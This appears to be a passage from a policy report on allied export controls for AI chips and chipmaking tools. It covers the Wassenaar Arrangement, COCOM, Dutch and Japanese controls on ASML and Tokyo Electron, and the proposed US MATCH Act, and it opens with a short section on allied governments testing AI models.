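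If the host country shares only its conclusion about a model, an ally cannot check it, and the host may have reasons to understate what its own company's model can do. The ally could instead bring its own secret questions and run them on the model in the developer's data centre, under joint supervision. The developer would not have to hand over its model, the ally would keep most of its questions private, and both would see the score. The ally's testers would need security clearance and considerable skill, which is a reason to train them in joint exercises long before they see anything sensitive.

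#### Developers' reluctance

When another government gets access to a company's models, the company's plans are more likely to leak and its engineers have another group of testers to help. A finding could also delay a launch while a competitor goes ahead. Companies have accepted testing by the American and British institutes partly because those institutes are skilled and can tell them something useful about their own models, whereas an ally's new institute has less to offer.

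Unless Congress requires AI developers to admit foreign testers, the US government can offer its allies only its own institute's findings, not access to the models. Even those findings may be confidential if the developer supplied the model on that condition. To make a credible offer, the government would need to agree with developers in advance on which allied institutes may test, how early, and what they may tell their own governments. Developers would accept this more readily if the allies agreed at the same time to recognise one another's tests, because each developer would then deal with one or two foreign teams instead of a new one in every country.

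## The Wassenaar Arrangement: common lists, national decisions

Governments have coordinated controls on sensitive exports since the start of the Cold War, so allies that wanted to govern chips together would have a model to copy. The main body for weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, is the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where negotiators agreed to create it in December 1995. Its 42 members agree on a list of goods to control, and each then decides for itself what its companies may sell. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are members, but Taiwan and China are not.

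### What members promise

Members adopted the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the Initial Elements, in July 1996. It makes each decision on a sale "the sole responsibility of each Participating State" (Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996). The text is not a treaty, so no court can hold a member to it, and no inspectors check what members do.

The first promise is to control the goods on two common lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use items such as lasers, machine tools and electronics. The dual-use list includes a Sensitive List, whose most critical items form a Very Sensitive List. Members promise "extreme vigilance" over very sensitive items, but each government can interpret that phrase for itself, so a member could claim to be vigilant while doing much less than the United States. According to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, a guide to the American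 rules, the United States responded to the promise by ending several licence exemptions for these items, apart from limited cases involving the EU, Japan and Canada.

The second promise is to tell the other members about some decisions. Suppose the Dutch government refuses to let a firm sell a sensitive laser to a buyer outside the arrangement, and notifies the other members. The buyer then orders a nearly identical laser from a South Korean firm. South Korea can still approve the sale, but if it does so within three years of the Dutch refusal, it is expected to tell the other members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. The laser may have left the country by then. The notice can't stop the sale, but it lets the Dutch complain, and Korean officials know beforehand that they will have to explain their decision.

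The Wassenaar Arrangement is open to any state that produces or exports arms or related industrial goods and meets its other criteria, but every member must agree to admit a new one. Cyprus is the only EU country outside, because Türkiye, which does not recognise its government, has kept it out. According to a diplomatic source in Vienna cited in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), China has never applied, and the United States and Japan might well object if it did.

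### How an item gets from Vienna into national law

Any member can propose a change to the lists. Technical experts debate the wording during the year, and the annual plenary meeting of all members usually decides in December. Governments then put the change into their own law, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains.

In a recent example, the plenary of 3–4 December 2025 updated the entry on ceramic composite materials, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). On 14 September 2026 the European Commission added ceramic composites reinforced with mullite, a mineral that withstands high temperatures, to its draft EU list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the draft followed the 2025 decisions, so this is almost certainly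 the same change. The EU's member governments and Parliament had two months to object. The new list took effect on 20 November, almost a year after the plenary, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). A French firm now needs a licence to export the material from the EU, and French officials decide whether to grant it.

The same plenary updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes. It also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater cameras and lights, because members no longer considered them militarily significant. Removing items benefits exporters and gives governments a reason to keep attending. None of the changes the chair made public concerned AI chips or chipmaking tools. The next plenary, on the arrangement's 30th anniversary, was due in Vienna in December 2026.

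This process is slow for AI hardware. A proposal made in March 2025 and approved that December would have reached EU law 20 months after it was made. If sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, quarterly sales grow about 4.6-fold in that time.

### COCOM, where members could block each other's sales

Wassenaar replaced a stricter body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, which began work in Paris in 1950. By the end, its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. For the more sensitive goods, a government that wanted to approve a sale had to ask the committee for an exception, and any other member could veto it.

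Like Wassenaar, COCOM had no treaty behind it and needed unanimity to add an item to its list, so a single objection could keep an item off. But any COCOM member could also block another member's sale of a listed item, which no Wassenaar member can do.

Allies accepted a foreign veto over their trade partly because they depended on American aid. The 1948 law that created the Marshall Plan, America's programme for rebuilding Western Europe, let officials withhold supplies that would be used to make goods the United States would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that knowingly allowed shipments of embargoed goods. This was a threat under the earlier test of inducements and threats, because it attached a new condition to aid that allies already received. But presidents could waive most of the penalties, and they did so and never cut off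 an ally's aid.

Historians disagree about how much this pressure mattered. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's *Western Economic Warfare 1947–1967* (1968) stressed American coercion through aid. Later work, including Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), gave more weight to Washington's reluctance to damage the alliance over trade and to the allies' own fear of the Soviet Union, especially after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The easing of controls fits both accounts, because American aid and the fear of war both declined in the mid-1950s. Britain led a successful push to shorten the lists in 1954. In 1957 it dropped the extra restrictions on trade with China despite American objections, and most other members followed.

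The United States also let COCOM members buy American technology with fewer licences, a reward that outlasted aid. From the 1980s it gave similar treatment to some non-members with comparable controls, such as Switzerland. This access was very valuable when American firms led most of the relevant industries.

American pressure on allies worked badly when Washington acted without the committee. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American sanctions to European companies that were using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France had accepted a joint veto in the committee for three decades, but they ordered their firms to fulfil the contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

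COCOM's veto also depended on exporters describing their goods truthfully. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied a Soviet shipyard with milling machines and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. The exporters had misdescribed the equipment in their licence applications, so committee members had no chance to object to the real sale.

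COCOM lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. By 1993 the governments it had worked against were potential partners, and its members closed it on 31 March 1994. The United States wanted the successor to limit sales to countries such as Iran, but the other members would not give the United States a veto over trade with countries that they didn't all regard as enemies. They also invited Russia to be a founding member, and Russia was unlikely to join a body where the United States could block its arms sales.

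### Russia's veto

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The first plenary after Russia's full-scale invasion met in Vienna at the end of November 2022, and Russia kept its seat. The other members can't expel it, because consensus gives every member a veto over changes to the lists, the rules and the membership, as the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) points out.

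According to the white paper, Russia had reportedly blocked important controls on emerging technologies. Members keep their negotiations confidential, so the evidence comes mostly from other governments and former officials, including Kevin Wolf, who used to run American export controls and testified to the US Senate in 2023. Russia may also be a convenient excuse for members who disliked a proposal and stayed quiet. But *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) review of 2025, gives the same explanation. SIPRI had earlier found that the three export-control regimes that include Russia, Wassenaar and the regimes for missiles and nuclear supplies, had trouble agreeing on statements, chairs and new kinds of controlled goods.

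All three regimes still made small updates, and SIPRI found no serious effort to dismantle them. Russia seems to have blocked what mattered to its rivals and let routine work continue. A chip regime that needed Russia's consent would probably complete routine work but little else.

### Controls outside the consensus

Other members responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. Japan restricted chipmaking tools in May 2023, and the Netherlands did so the same year. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven EU countries with national lists covering emerging technologies, including France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands.

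Under EU law, once the Commission has published a country's national control list, any other EU government can require licences for the same items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes. If Germany uses the Dutch list, a German exporter faces the same licence requirement as a Dutch one. But Germany doesn't have to, so a firm with factories in both countries could need a licence in one and not the other, which the Commission called the risk of a "patchwork".

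A uniform EU list was harder to achieve. The Commission may add items only to reflect commitments that EU countries have accepted as members of the international regimes, and Russia was blocking the regimes. In 2024 the Council of the European Union, where the national governments meet, asked the Commission to examine whether commitments those governments had accepted within the regimes could be enough. On 23 May 2025 all 27 governments told the Commission they had accepted extra commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission relied on this in its *Commission Delegated Regulation* of September 2025, which added the items even though they weren't on Wassenaar's own list.

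The November 2026 update used the same route. It added equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, for inspecting the masks that carry a chip's pattern, and for cleaning single wafers, along with some advanced computing chips. The chip items have their own entries, 3A501 and 3B501, separate from the older Wassenaar entries for electronics and the tools to make them, which begin at 3A001 and 3B001. The British government's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) also lists the updates agreed in the regimes separately from controls on chipmaking tools and advanced computing that reflect Britain's "wider international commitments". Both sets of changes were due to take effect in early December.

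| System | Who must agree to list an item | Who decides on a sale | What one objector can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | All 17 members | All 17, for sensitive goods going to the Soviet bloc or China | New listings and individual sales |
| Wassenaar | All 42 members | The exporter's government | New listings |
| Extra EU controls | All 27 governments | The exporter's government | New EU-wide listings |
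| National lists | One government | That government | Nothing |

The EU's solution kept unanimity but used it in a smaller group with more in common. It shows that none of the 26 EU countries in Wassenaar opposed these controls strongly enough to stop them. It is much weaker evidence about India, South Africa and Türkiye, which also have vetoes in Wassenaar and might have objected to chip controls aimed mainly at China even if Russia had not.

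Controls adopted outside Wassenaar are harder for non-members to copy. SIPRI notes that many of these countries use the Wassenaar lists as a reference point. Malaysia or Singapore can copy a Wassenaar entry without appearing to take sides between Washington and Beijing, but copying an entry that only American allies have adopted could look like siding with Washington.

### Do weak obligations explain weak results?

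Wassenaar's weak obligations only partly explain its membership, though they are commonly thought to be why it attracted many members and why it achieves little. COCOM could block sales and ended with 17 members, while Wassenaar can't and has grown from 33 to 42. But six of the nine later members are now EU countries, which have to apply the EU's control list anyway, so joining added almost nothing to their obligations. The other three joined over 11 years: South Africa in 2006, Mexico in 2012 and India in 2017. Weak obligations did make Russian membership possible, but they didn't bring in China, and they can't explain Taiwan's absence, since most members don't recognise it as a state.

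The claim about results is harder to test because refusals are confidential and outsiders can't count the sales that never happened. Weak obligations clearly left Wassenaar without control over individual sales, and the Dutch laser could still reach its buyer from South Korea. But the failure to list new technologies since 2022 came from requiring consensus in a large and divided group, not from weak obligations.

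Suppose each member has an independent 2% chance of objecting to a proposal. With *n* members, the chance that nobody objects is 0.98^*n*, which is 71% for 17 members and 43% for 42. If one member objects on principle, the chance is zero. So adding members can weaken an agreement even if its obligations stay the same.

Consensus works better when members want roughly the same thing. According to *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022), an American law-journal article, the major powers probably still share some interest in stopping the spread of chemical and biological weapons. They share no such interest in restricting AI chips, because China wants to buy them and the United States wants to prevent that.

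### The case for consensus

Small states have good reasons to want a veto. Suppose 42 governments vote by majority on banning sales of a lithography machine that only a Dutch company makes. The Netherlands would bear nearly all the cost, while the other 41 would still get the security benefit. They would therefore have an incentive to vote for a stricter ban than they would accept if their own firms were losing the sales.

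A veto also makes joining safer. An ally that can block new obligations only needs to judge the current agreement, while one that can be outvoted also has to guess what the others may demand in ten years. This matters a great deal for a chip registry, because allies already fear that others will later use it to limit their computing power. And as long as each government issues its own licences, outvoting a member doesn't prevent it from approving sales that the others want stopped.

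Consensus also protects against mistakes. A government that knows its industry well may object that a proposed rule would cover harmless products, and under majority voting the others could ignore the objection.

### What a chip regime could copy

The control list is the part of Wassenaar that a chip regime could adopt most easily. The regime's members need one definition of an AI chip, and Wassenaar's experts have decades of practice at writing definitions that customs officers in 42 countries can apply. But members would need to revise the performance limits much faster than Wassenaar does. Experts could propose new limits every three months, and these would take effect after 30 days unless several members objected. Members could use a slower process to add new kinds of goods.

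Refusal notices are also worth copying, but they would need to arrive sooner. If Singapore refuses a suspicious order for 2,000 chips, the buyer can approach a Malaysian distributor the same week, so a notice that arrives after 60 days is of little use. A chip regime could require members to share the buyer's name and real owners within two or three days, and to consult the refusing government before approving a similar order. EU governments already have to consult each other in this way, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has a comparable rule. Malaysia would still make the final decision, so allies would give up much less control than COCOM required.

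Al Ramiah and colleagues include Wassenaar among the models for their proposed "pause button", alongside the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes, but Wassenaar has no system for checking compliance. A government could ignore an illegal chip sale, or never report it, and the other members couldn't find out through Wassenaar. The Toshiba case shows that even a veto over sales can't make up for the lack of compliance checks. Inspectors can at least check chips by comparing a sample from the registry with what is in the data centre.

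To add an item to its control list, a chip regime could require the consent of the countries whose firms make the item, plus a majority of the other members. A ban on a lithography machine would then need the Netherlands to agree, but not Argentina. If five governments hold a veto and each has a 2% chance of using it, a proposal with majority support among the other members passes about 90% of the time. Countries that only buy chips would lose their veto over the list, but they might accept this in exchange for a veto over new duties imposed on them, such as inspections of their data centres. The weakness is that China could concentrate its offers on the few governments that can still block a proposal.

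Members would also need a way to suspend a state that turns hostile, and they would have to agree on it at the start, since that state would veto it later. The usual solution is "consensus minus one", in which everyone except the accused has to agree. Under that rule, suspending Russia from Wassenaar in 2022 would have required the votes of all 41 other members, so any one of them could have blocked it. Requiring only four-fifths of the members would prevent a single state from doing this, though small allies might then worry about being suspended after a quarrel with Washington.

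## Matching controls: the Netherlands, Japan and the United States

The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking tools in 2023, outside the Wassenaar Arrangement and after direct talks with the United States. The United States had asked them for matching controls, which are national export controls that another government accepts as equivalent to its own. Each country keeps its own law and issues its own licences. Two governments can list the same machine and still disagree about whether their controls match, because one may refuse every Chinese order while the other judges each buyer separately and lets engineers keep repairing older machines.

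The talks mattered most to ASML and to Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking tools. ASML earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

### The machine that never reached China

Besides its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, ASML makes older ones that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. A factory can get close to what EUV does by exposing the same layer several times with an immersion machine, but the process is slower and produces more faulty chips.

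EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to send one to China. The Dutch government granted a licence in 2018 for a machine worth about $150 million. American officials then asked The Hague to stop the sale. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the US Commerce Department had also checked whether it could block the sale on its own, and had found that American parts made up less than 25% of the machine's value, the threshold for applying US rules. The Dutch government did not renew the licence when it expired in mid-2019, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

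The Dutch gave Washington what it wanted on EUV machines without announcing a general ban, so they kept the formal right to decide each application. The concession cost ASML little revenue, since other customers were waiting for every EUV machine it could build. Washington had no legal power over the sale at the time, though it could have changed its threshold for claiming jurisdiction. Of all the Dutch concessions, this one looks the most voluntary.

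### The US rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring its companies to get a licence before supplying Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and officials would normally refuse one. The rules covered logic chips at 16 nanometres or below and the more advanced kinds of memory. They also barred Americans from helping such factories, even when the equipment involved was foreign.

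Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lost sales immediately, while their foreign competitors could mostly keep selling. A Chinese factory that could no longer buy an American etching machine could try Tokyo Electron, and it could still order immersion machines from ASML. The United States had taken the loss before asking its allies to follow. That made the request more credible, but it also gave the allies a reason to delay, because their firms could gain while American firms were shut out.

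In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told the newspaper NRC that her country would not copy the American rules one for one. On 27 January 2023 officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington. They published no text, so each government could present its later rules as its own decision. Mezha.Media, summarising the Financial Times, reports that the deal became public only in March, when Schreinemacher wrote to the Dutch parliament.

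In *Letter to parliament on additional export control measures*, Schreinemacher (2023) announced national controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. She limited them to technologies in which the Netherlands has a "unique and leading position" and said any further restrictions should be multilateral, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). The government also planned to propose the same controls in the multilateral regimes, where Russia could block them.

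The Dutch controls required ASML to apply for licences to ship its most advanced immersion machines, as TechNode's *ASML responds to Dutch export controls on semiconductor technology to China* (2023) describes. Washington did not get controls on older immersion machines, a rule requiring officials to refuse every licence, or an end to repairs on machines already in China.

### What Japan and the Netherlands adopted

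Japan announced on 31 March 2023 that it would add 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The rules took effect on 23 July. Exporters can use a simplified licence for 42 friendly countries and territories but need an individual licence for each sale to China. The Japanese government did not mention China or promise to refuse licences, and its trade minister said he expected little effect on Japanese companies.

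The Dutch regulation took effect on 1 September. It covers equipment that either uses a certain technology or exceeds a set level of performance, according to the think tank CSIS, which published an English translation. For immersion machines, the key measure is how precisely the machine aligns one layer of a chip with the next, and the Dutch set the threshold at 1.5 nanometres. The government called the rule "country-neutral", as Mobile World Live reported, but in practice it mattered little to any large buyer except China.

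The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict some sales but chose the list of controlled items, the wording and the licensing policy themselves. The United States accepted rules narrower than its own.

### What the controls cost, and how China responded

The first round of controls cost the two companies much less than many investors had feared. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. Its share of Tokyo Electron's revenue rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to about 44% the following year. Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of the older machines that the rules did not cover, partly because they expected tighter rules later.

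ASML earned €27 billion in China over three years, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Japan and the Netherlands had adopted a version of the controls that satisfied Washington for a while and cost them very little. That revenue is also the best evidence for American critics who say the allies' controls were too narrow.

China's response was mostly indirect. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker. On 3 July, three days after the Dutch published their regulation, it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium, which goes into radar and power chips. Beijing did not officially link the two decisions. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened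 Japan more directly, warning of severe economic retaliation if it restricted more equipment, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals.

In a separate dispute in 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Beijing retaliated by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of parts within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order that November. An ally that restricts more sales to China has to consider the risk of similar retaliation as well as the lost revenue.

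### How the Dutch took over American licences

In October 2023 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau tightened the American equipment rules, partly to make them more effective (BIS 2023). It set the American-content threshold at zero for immersion machines slightly less precise than the Dutch limit, with errors of up to 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. Two ASML models, the 1970i and the 1980i, now needed an American licence for those factories although the Netherlands did not restrict them. Washington made this change alone, although Schreinemacher had wanted further restrictions to be multilateral.

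In January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two of its newer models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. The Dutch then extended their licensing to ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines. The new requirement took effect on 7 September 2024, according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). Reinette Klever, then trade minister, said she had made the decision "for reasons of security". ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences for these machines.

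The September 2024 change therefore stopped few sales that the United States could not already stop. It mainly moved the decision to The Hague. China criticised it anyway, as Mobile World Live reported. The Dutch could have left both the decision and the blame to Washington, but they preferred to control the licences. This is good evidence that governments value making these decisions themselves.

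On 1 April 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its export controls. The Dutch government's *Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025) describes the change as covering only a very limited number of technologies.

### Three ways to reward or impose equivalence

The United States has used or proposed three legal designs for dealing with an ally's controls.

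| Design | What the ally must do | What a matching ally gets | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence exception, September 2024 | Adopt equivalent controls on each listed item | Trade in that item without a US licence | Their buyers need US licences |
| Exemption from the foreign direct product rule, December 2024 | Be on a US list of countries | Its exporters avoid the new US rule | US rules cover their exports to China |
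| MATCH Act, 2026 | Ban listed sales and servicing within 150 days | Its own government refuses the licences | US officials refuse them instead |

In September 2024, the United States introduced new controls on quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking tools and other technologies. Exporters needed a licence for almost every destination, but the Commerce Department waived the requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. A country could qualify for one item and not another, and the department kept a public table of which countries qualified for each.

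This was a new restriction with an exemption, so by the earlier test of inducements and threats it did not make a matching ally better off than before. But the restriction had a reasonable purpose of its own, because a Chinese buyer can order an item in a country that does not control it and ship it home. The United States would have wanted some protection against that even if it had no interest in getting allies to change their laws. An ally that did not match also lost little, because its buyers could still apply for licences.

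The December 2024 exemption involved more pressure. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that American officials were telling allies they might use the foreign direct product rule if Tokyo Electron and ASML kept giving China access to advanced technology. On 2 December, Commerce applied the rule to a range of chipmaking tools bound for China, including tools made abroad. It exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

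The exemption let Japan and the Netherlands keep control over their own licensing. They already had that control before the rule, so the exemption was valuable only because the rule existed. Washington could also remove a country from the list at any time. For South Korea, the message was that Washington would impose American controls on a country whose own controls it considered too weak. Still, the rule left more to national governments than the MATCH Act would, because it set no deadline and did not require Japan or the Netherlands to refuse every licence.

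### What the MATCH Act would require

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* would turn this pressure into a legal timetable. Members of both parties introduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2026. The Senate text (U.S. Senate, 2026) applies to every "allied supplier country", which means any country that makes the listed equipment and is not an adversary, even if it is not a formal ally.

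| Days after the bill becomes law | What American officials must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Begin talks with each supplier country |
| 60 | Send Congress a list of the equipment and Chinese factories covered |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives |
| 150 | Apply the controls to US-made tools, and certify whether each ally has matched them |
| 180 | Certify that every such sale needs an American or allied licence that officials will refuse |
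| 240 | Latest date for certifying an ally that has received the one-time extension |

To match, an ally has to adopt two kinds of control, or policies with the same practical effect. The first bans sending the listed equipment anywhere in China, apart from some foreign-owned factories. The second bans supplying named Chinese companies with nearly any item subject to US law, or servicing such items there. These companies include SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and any Chinese firm that makes chip tools. Servicing includes remote help, software updates and training. The Dutch system of judging each application separately would qualify only if officials refused nearly all of them.

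The equipment list must include every immersion DUV machine. Officials would also add any tool that China cannot make well enough or in sufficient volume, which the bill defines as 75% of demand. They would judge this as of the date the bill becomes law, so a tool could apparently stay on the list after a Chinese firm had learned to make an equally good one.

If an ally has not matched the controls by the deadline, the Commerce and State Departments must certify that the ally has not adopted them, that the departments have exhausted diplomacy, that diplomacy has failed, and that more delay would materially harm US national security. Officials would not be able to certify instead that talks are going well. Commerce must then extend American jurisdiction to the ally's equipment, either by controlling the machines directly or by restricting the American components inside them.

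The only relief is a single extension of up to 90 days. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy must agree to it, and officials must certify that the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strong. An ally still negotiating over whether to match them would therefore not qualify.

American jurisdiction would cover almost everything. The definition includes every foreign product with any American content, and any product that contains a chip presumed to come from a process using American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip. Commerce may lift the controls once an ally has adopted equivalent ones, but it must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own.

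A non-binding passage in the Senate text describes an agreement reached partly through "positive incentives" as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". Officials must also describe and assess such incentives in their 90-day briefing. But the bill does not name or fund any incentive, or authorise officials to offer anything they cannot already offer, whereas its penalty for refusing is detailed and mandatory.

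The countrywide ban does not apply to existing factories in China whose owners are headquartered outside countries of concern. This exception works as a concession to some allies, since Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan all have such factories. The Netherlands has no comparable factory there and gets no similar concession.

The House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would expire after five years and lacks the Senate text's passage on positive incentives. It is also harsher on allies that cooperate, because it would extend controls unless officials can certify that all allies have matched them, whereas the Senate text would have each ally assessed separately. Most of the resulting rules would apply only to exports from countries that have not matched, but the licence requirement for servicing has no such limit. If the Netherlands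 refused, Japanese engineers could apparently need American licences to repair Japanese machines, even if Japan had matched the controls.

### Why an ally would match, and why it would resent it

To illustrate the costs with invented numbers, suppose a servicing and sales ban would reduce Dutch profits by €3 billion a year, and the Dutch value control over their own licences at €0.5 billion.

| Situation | Dutch payoff (billion euros a year) |
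|---|---|
| No MATCH Act | 0 |
| The Dutch match the US controls | −3 |
| The Dutch refuse, and US rules stop all the same sales | −3.5 |
| The Dutch refuse, and US rules stop 80% of the sales | −2.9 |

These figures exclude the security benefit of keeping the machines out of China because it is nearly the same whether Dutch or American officials refuse the licence. If US rules are fully effective, matching them leaves the Netherlands €0.5 billion better off than refusing to match, so a Dutch government that follows its interests will match. The country will still be €3 billion worse off than without the bill, so the participation condition holds only because the bill makes refusing to match worse.

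The last row shows how the threat could fail. Refusing would become the better choice if ASML could replace its American parts, or if European courts and governments told it to ignore American rules. Britain and France gave companies such orders over the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. But ASML depends on its San Diego plant for EUV light sources, so defiance would be riskier for it.

If Dutch leaders thought the existing controls were too weak, keeping the machines out of China might be worth more to them than €3 billion, and they would be matching partly for their own security. Their statements in late 2026 suggest that they do not think the controls are too weak.

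### The Dutch objections

Dutch ministers first objected to the bill in spring 2026. In written answers to parliament, the government said it had raised the bill with members of Congress and the administration, and that its main concern was the extraterritorial effect. It accepted that security considerations are decisive in export control, but held that each country decides for itself what its security requires.

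In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington and came away irritated. NL Times quotes him as saying that export control works best when countries "cooperate out of conviction". That month the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. According to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026), the government hoped this would persuade Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions.

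By November the Dutch tone was sharper. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) that Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that his priority was to get the bill out of the annual defence legislation, because linking the two had made its adoption much more likely.

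On the same day, almost every party present in the Dutch parliament supported a motion calling on Congress not to adopt the bill "in this form", which leaves room for a different bill (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). The parties acknowledged that the two countries share security concerns about sensitive chip technology, but objected to the ban on maintaining machines already delivered. A week later a parliamentary committee took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress, warning that the legislation replaces partnership with coercion (Nieuws.nl, *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

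The servicing ban is the most expensive part for ASML, which has more than 300 machines operating in China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. Based on 2025 revenue, ASML would lose €4.6–4.9 billion in sales a year. Investors seem to take the risk seriously, since JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% in early December. The loss would be smaller if China's share of ASML's revenue falls to about 20% in 2026, as the company expects, a figure Dutch MPs cited in their questions to the government.

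Dassen also argues that limiting sales will make Chinese firms build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Huawei's rise in AI chips after Washington restricted Nvidia's sales to China lends his argument some support. The counterargument is that China has been trying to replace foreign tools for years anyway, and will buy the best foreign machines only until it can copy them.

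Critics add that Washington is asking allies for more than it asks of itself, because American firms such as Nvidia can still sell some advanced AI chips to China. That complaint would be much weaker if Congress also passed the proposed ban on Blackwell-class chips, which is in the same defence package.

### The sponsors' case

The MATCH Act's sponsors start from the fact that American toolmakers already face stricter rules than their allied competitors. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Andy Kim's office, quotes the Republican senator Pete Ricketts as saying the present situation "puts American companies last". It also quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a supporter, who points out that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and the United States' third largest.

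This grievance predates the bill. In August 2024 Lofgren and Padilla (2024), two Democrats from California, where the three big American toolmakers have their headquarters, asked Commerce to pause new unilateral controls until it had shown they would not damage American competitiveness. They were still willing to put pressure on allies, and said they would support tariffs, where necessary, on allied technology that competes with American companies in the US market.

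The security argument for a countrywide rule is that the present rules mostly target particular companies and factories, so a listed company can buy through a front company. A countrywide rule would remove the need to guess who the real buyer is. Sponsors also want to end repairs, because a ban on new sales would do little at first. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for about three years of expansion, according to IO+. Without maintenance, the share of usable chips from their factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

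That speed would hurt the United States too. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that cutting off CXMT and YMTC abruptly would raise memory prices for electronics makers and data centres when memory is already scarce. It also predicts that China would retaliate, and notes that China has already restricted exports of many critical minerals. These harms give allies some reason to doubt that Washington would apply the threatened controls in full.

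Sponsors describe the deadline as leverage for diplomacy. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it prudent to work with allies before imposing extraterritorial controls. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, welcomes the bill as a way to "hold our allies' feet to the fire". An earlier bipartisan letter from lawmakers asked the administration to set allies "clear and reasonable deadlines" and then act alone if necessary, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China*.

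### Did threats make agreement possible?

The history gives this argument some support. The January 2023 understanding came less than four months after Washington imposed its own rules. The Dutch expansion of September 2024 came after the United States had claimed jurisdiction over the same two machines, and two months after reports that Washington might go further. The Hague and Tokyo probably would not have acted at the same time and to the same extent without American pressure.

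Threats can also help allies that would cooperate but fear that others won't. If Japan and the Netherlands each worry that the other's firms will take the orders its own firms give up, a common American deadline removes that fear, because neither country's firms can profit from holding out. An ally's trade minister can also blame Washington when domestic companies complain.

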